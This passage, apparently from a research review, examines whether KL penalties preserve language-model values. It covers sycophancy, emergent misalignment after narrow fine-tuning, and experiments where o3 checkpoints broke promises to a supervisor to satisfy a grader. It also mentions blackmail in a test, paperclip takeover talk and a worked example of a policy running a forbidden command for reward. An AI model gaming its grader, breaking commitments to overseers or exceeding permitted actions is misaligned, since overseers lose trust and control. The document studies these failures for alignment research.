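The correction also does nothing in the most common kind of dataset, which has one vote per pair, because n and n_eff are then both 1 whatever the value of ρ. The correlation that matters in such a dataset is between votes on different pairs. If annotators tend to favour responses that agree with the user in 50,000 different conversations, a reward model can learn that agreeing is good. Even with 100 votes per pair, a developer who applied the formula to each pair separately would count more than 450,000 effective votes in favour of agreeing. To correct for this,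 the developer would have to discount whole groups of comparisons that might share a bias, which requires suspecting the bias in advance.

A developer also can't estimate ρ from the votes alone on factual questions. A 90% majority looks the same whether the annotators recognised the right answer or fell for the same wrong one. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs some questions with known answers, or a judge who doesn't share the annotators' likely mistakes. ρ will also vary between topics, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that the pressure to agree differs with the content and with how the annotators worked.

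*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because asking annotators which response is better doesn't distinguish a better answer from one that is only more agreeable. This is right about collecting more of the same judgments, but too strong as a claim about all comparisons, since a developer could give annotators the facts or ask them to judge accuracy separately from tone.

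A developer who suspects a particular bias can train against it directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes keeping the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce, while preventing it from agreeing with users more often than it did before training. This works even if every annotator shares the bias, because the limit doesn't depend on their votes. But a limit on all agreement also blocks useful changes, such as teaching a model to accept valid corrections it used to reject.

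## Whether staying close to the base model prevents value drift

Limiting a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its base model could also guard against changes nobody anticipated, including changes in the model's values, whereas a limit on agreeing with users guards only against a bias the developer already suspects. But limiting the divergence helps only if it rises when values change and the starting values are worth keeping.

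### Which stage of training sets the values

Bhatia and colleagues followed models through each stage of post-training to see when the models' values changed. The researchers started with four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, drawn from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgments and found 92% agreement.

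Supervised fine-tuning changed the models most, and quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, made neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on the other dataset, Alpaca, which contains synthetic examples of following instructions, made it 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more likely to stay neutral.

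The datasets lean the same way. About 72% of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those were refusals, which GPT-3.5 often produced. In Alpaca, 67% of the related examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and few probably meant to teach a position on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. The models' values mostly stayed where SFT had left them. The researchers describe the drift as minimal to none, which is a little too strong, since SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. They think values moved so little because the preferred and rejected responses in most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed in tone or length,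 so comparing them taught the models little about which stance to take.

To test this, they had a larger model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained some policies to prefer the supportive responses and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the rise, in percentage points, in the stance rewarded during training for Llama 3 3B, averaged over the 11 topics.

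| Method | WildChat start, support rewarded | WildChat start, opposition rewarded | Alpaca start, support rewarded | Alpaca start, opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 5 | 5 | 36 |
| DPO | 42 | 49 | 11 | 27 |
| SimPO | 17 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Preference training can change values a lot when the comparisons are about values. On abortion, DPO made the WildChat model 84 points more supportive or 90 points more opposed, depending on the labels.

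Bhatia and colleagues credit the KL penalty for PPO's small effect on the WildChat model, but the table gives reasons to doubt this. PPO used the same penalty coefficient, 0.05, when it moved the Alpaca model 36 points towards opposition. SimPO has no reference model, yet it changed values less than DPO, which has one. DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of the other two methods, which could account for much of the difference. (The paper prints identical Alpaca figures for Qwen 3 4B, presumably by mistake, so the last two columns are less certain than the others.) Better evidence comes from runs in which the researchers varied only PPO's β. Values stayed close to the SFT model's when β was large and drifted further when it was small.

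### What a later penalty protects

A KL penalty that begins after SFT preserves whatever values SFT produced. For the WildChat model, these include the refusals it learned from GPT-3.5 and the 38-point shift on immigration. After a reference reset, the penalty preserves the values of a later checkpoint instead.

The same pattern appears in much larger models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The production versions had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved much alike on tests of harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task.

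The team cautions that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. Commenters on Google DeepMind's post suggested less flattering explanations, such as that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety is weak or that the tests miss the properties it affects. One asked how much of the behavior came from pretraining and how much from SFT, which a comparison of these two versions can't show.

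If SFT sets a model's values, a developer might try to remove examples that show unwanted traits from the SFT data. The team's next update, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. So even a developer who filters the data carefully may get a reference model with an unwanted trait, which the KL penalty will then help preserve.

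### Distance and forgetting

The best evidence that distance from the starting model matters comes from research on lost skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found the R² of 0.96 between forgetting and KL divergence, cited earlier from the RLHF Book, in a very small image classifier. For language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71, which is still a fairly close relationship.

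In a small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothes. Any even digit was a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. The networks that ended up furthest from the original on the digit task forgot the most about clothes. SFT on arbitrary correct labels moved the network far and made it forget a lot, while reinforcement learning kept it closer to the original. When the researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network and used those for SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

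The same contrast appeared when Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct was trained on math, chemistry questions and tool use. GRPO, without any KL penalty, improved the new skill while scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing older skills.

The difference came from whether the model trained on its own answers. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains on responses the current model has just produced. Reinforcing the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which penalised wrong answers but took all its responses from other sources, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and suitable conditions on the policy, on-policy training converges to the correct policy nearest the starting point. That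 policy is Dymetman's filtered model, if the network can represent it.

These results fit Bhatia's finding that SFT changes values more than preference training usually does. But they show a loss of skill rather than a change of values, and the calculation used only the KL divergence on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues also have not yet explained why a shift on one task disrupts others, or tested the relationship in the largest models. They started from an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment supports staying near a model that already behaves well but gives no reason to stay near a raw base model.

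### How much distance a change of values takes

The KL divergence between two models' full responses is always at least as large as the divergence between the stances those responses express. If a model supports a policy in half its answers and training raises that to 90%, the KL divergence on that question must be at least 0.37 nats. If a developer kept the divergence below 0.02 nats per response, no stance could shift by more than 10 percentage points on the prompts covered by the limit.

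Limits used in practice are far looser. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats, and small changes in wording can easily add up to that much, since a shift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 6 nats over a 300-token answer. A policy 6 nats from its reference could have the same values and a different style, or opposite values and nearly the same style. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't show that values have changed, though a small one can rule out a change.

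This lends some support to the common objection that a KL penalty mostly keeps a model's sentences natural and does little to constrain its plans. A plan can depend on one short decision, such as whether to run a command that a supervisor has forbidden. Raising the probability of running it from 1% to 90% adds 3.8 nats of KL divergence. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, that averages less than 0.004 nats per token, which would be hard to notice. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.19. If running the command is the only way to finish a task worth a reward of 1, the expected reward rises by 0.89, which outweighs the penalty.

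When an agent acts by writing commands, KL divergence includes changes in those commands, and a larger β would prevent the change in this example. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that KL divergence does not measure changes in plans.

The usual penalty also treats losing a view differently from gaining one. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on math problems, points out that it penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but not the absence of responses the reference model would give. If the reference model expresses a minority view in 10% of its answers, reducing that to one in a million adds only 0.11 nats to the divergence, while an increase from one in a million to 10% adds 1.06. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which is 1.06 nats for the loss of the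 minority view. A developer who worries about a model's values becoming narrower should therefore measure the divergence in both directions.

### When a narrow lesson changes everything

These calculations cover only the prompts on which the developer measures divergence, and some of the largest known changes in values appear on other prompts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers, some of them racist or sexist, to everyday questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular aesthetic preferences.

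Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many kinds of characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. To predict how training on a response will affect the model, they ask what sort of character would have written it. A programmer who inserts security flaws into code without being asked is more likely than most to be malicious, so training a model on such code also makes other malicious behavior more likely.

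Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose the model initially gives the Assistant a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, and a malicious character is three times as likely as a benign one to write each flawed program. Ten such programs multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, which raises the chance to 98%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would be equally likely to write it, and the odds wouldn't change. In a technique called inoculation prompting, researchers train on the same flawed code but add a request for it to the prompt, and the broad misalignment largely disappears.

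Updating in proportion to the evidence does not stop a model from drawing a conclusion that the developer never meant to teach. If hundreds of examples of the same behavior are evidence of a bad character, a large change toward that character is the correct update under Bayes' rule.

Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning is exactly Bayesian is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also expect their account to become less complete if post-training grows enough to teach new kinds of goal-directed behavior. But research on models' internal activity supports part of the account. When GPT-4o became misaligned in this way, a pattern of activity that controlled the behavior also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

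Another possible explanation is that narrow fine-tuning erases some of a model's safety training and lets older behavior return. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with the pretrained model they came from, question by question. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, the misaligned models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the pretrained model's, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions. Scores also differed significantly from the pretrained model's in all seven misaligned models. A return to the base model therefore explains at most part of the misalignment. The paper also found that misalignment usually increased as the model learned the narrow data more thoroughly, and changing the learning-rate schedule didn't prevent this.

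### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a distance penalty preserves values, reported in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly bad answers in one of four fields. Some runs added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the training examples. Others mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because a misaligned model assigns them a much lower probability than an aligned one does.

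The researchers then asked general questions unrelated to the training data, and others from the same field. They wanted a defense that would reduce bad answers in general but preserve the narrow behavior the training taught, since a company that sells fine-tuning needs to let customers teach unusual behavior. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic judge rated misaligned.

| Training data | General: no defense | General: KL penalty | General: added examples | Same field: no defense | Same field: KL penalty | Same field: added examples |
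|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% on every dataset, even though the researchers measured divergence only on questions from one field. This suggests that distance from the base model on the training prompts has some connection with values elsewhere. The penalty also weakened the narrow lesson by 31% to 62%. Each figure comes from a single run.

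The KL penalty reduced accuracy much more when the new task contradicted what the model already knew. Kaczér and colleagues made up algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%, but with the penalty it stayed at 1% or below. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a small reinforcement learning test on grade-school math, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

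The fixed penalty blocked the new behavior on the algebra problems even though the evidence for it was strong, with correct answers and thousands of consistent examples. This supports letting the distance from the base model depend on the evidence. But the flawed answers about law and medicine were just as consistent and nearly as plentiful. A rule based only on the quantity and consistency of the feedback would have loosened the penalty in both cases, and loosening it for the flawed answers would have brought back the broad misalignment.

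The added examples avoided most of this trade-off. They reduced general misalignment slightly more than the KL penalty did, and the model still learned the narrow lesson and learned the algebra just as well. The examples supply evidence about how the model should behave outside the narrow field, which a distance penalty can't do. The KL penalty, however, produced fewer incoherent answers.

A penalty also protects values only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

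### Later checkpoints and the grader

A model's values can also change while its behavior in training looks the same. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever will score highly. As long as the intended behavior scores highest, both kinds of model give the same responses, and the KL divergence between them on those prompts is zero.

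Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how any model had behaved, so any difference between the copies had to come from how they used that information.

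In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly wanted. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result, as did tests of harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and fictional European laws. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't simply more responsive to any document.

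The increase was clear on some evaluations but small or uncertain on others, including ordinary agentic coding. It might have occurred because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found none that fitted. They also tested the method on models trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party but did worse with a model trained to please users, which often still sided with the grader.

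These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning preserves a model's values because it keeps the model close to its starting point. The Gemini comparison measured behavior on ordinary tests, where a model that follows the grader may look well behaved. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would get. Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints and didn't vary a KL penalty, so a penalty might have slowed the change. But the developer would have measured the divergence on training prompts, where a model that follows the grader can behave identically to one that does what the developer wants. To detect this drift, a developer has to create situations in which the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want.

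### Whether the starting values deserve protection

Even if a penalty for moving away from the base model preserved its values perfectly, the result would only be as good as those values. The case for trusting the pretrained model is that human writing contains a great deal of moral knowledge, including what people owe each other, how they argue about it and what they regret, and no set of preference labels covers nearly as much.

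The persona selection model adds a safety argument for staying close to the base model. If an assistant's character comes from characters in human writing, its faults should be recognisable ones, such as ambition or resentment, and researchers can look for signs of them in the model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues note that the direction in a model's activity most associated with being an assistant already exists in the base model, where it corresponds to helpful, professional people. Heavy post-training could move a model away from these familiar characters and make it harder to understand.

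But a pretrained model also reproduces cruelty, fraud and propaganda. Its training text comes disproportionately from people who write a lot online, and nobody chose them to represent humanity. Its examples of artificial intelligence are particularly poor because so many come from stories in which machines turn against people. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips, a goal taken from well-known discussions of AI risk. Marks and colleagues also want models to have traits that human characters rarely show, such as being comfortable with being switched off. Staying close to the base model would preserve goals like making paperclips and keep the model from acquiring these new traits.

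Some large moves from the base model are clearly worthwhile, most plainly in safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models to stay safe after other people fine-tuned them. Within the range it considered, policies that moved further from the reference model during safety training were safer after the later fine-tuning. A tighter KL limit left too little room to find a policy that would stay safe.

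A base model's values are also unclear. Bhatia and colleagues had to add the word "Response:" after each question to get base models to answer at all. A base model continues text as many different authors might, so its average stance depends on the prompt and may not match any person's view. A neutral average can come from balanced answers, from equal amounts of support and opposition, or from text that never addresses the question. Treating that average as the correct position, and every departure from it as drift, is therefore unjustified.

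Developers therefore have good reason to choose their reference model for its behavior. Kaczér and colleagues penalized distance from a model that had already been through safety training, so their results are not evidence for staying close to a raw base model. *ARMOR* made a similar choice on math problems, measuring distance from the best checkpoint so far because penalizing distance from the base model made performance deteriorate rapidly.

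Another option is to change the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of harmful ones made it behave worse. They suggest writing stories about AI systems with admirable characters and including them in pretraining or in a separate stage soon after it. A KL penalty during later fine-tuning would help preserve these deliberately chosen values.
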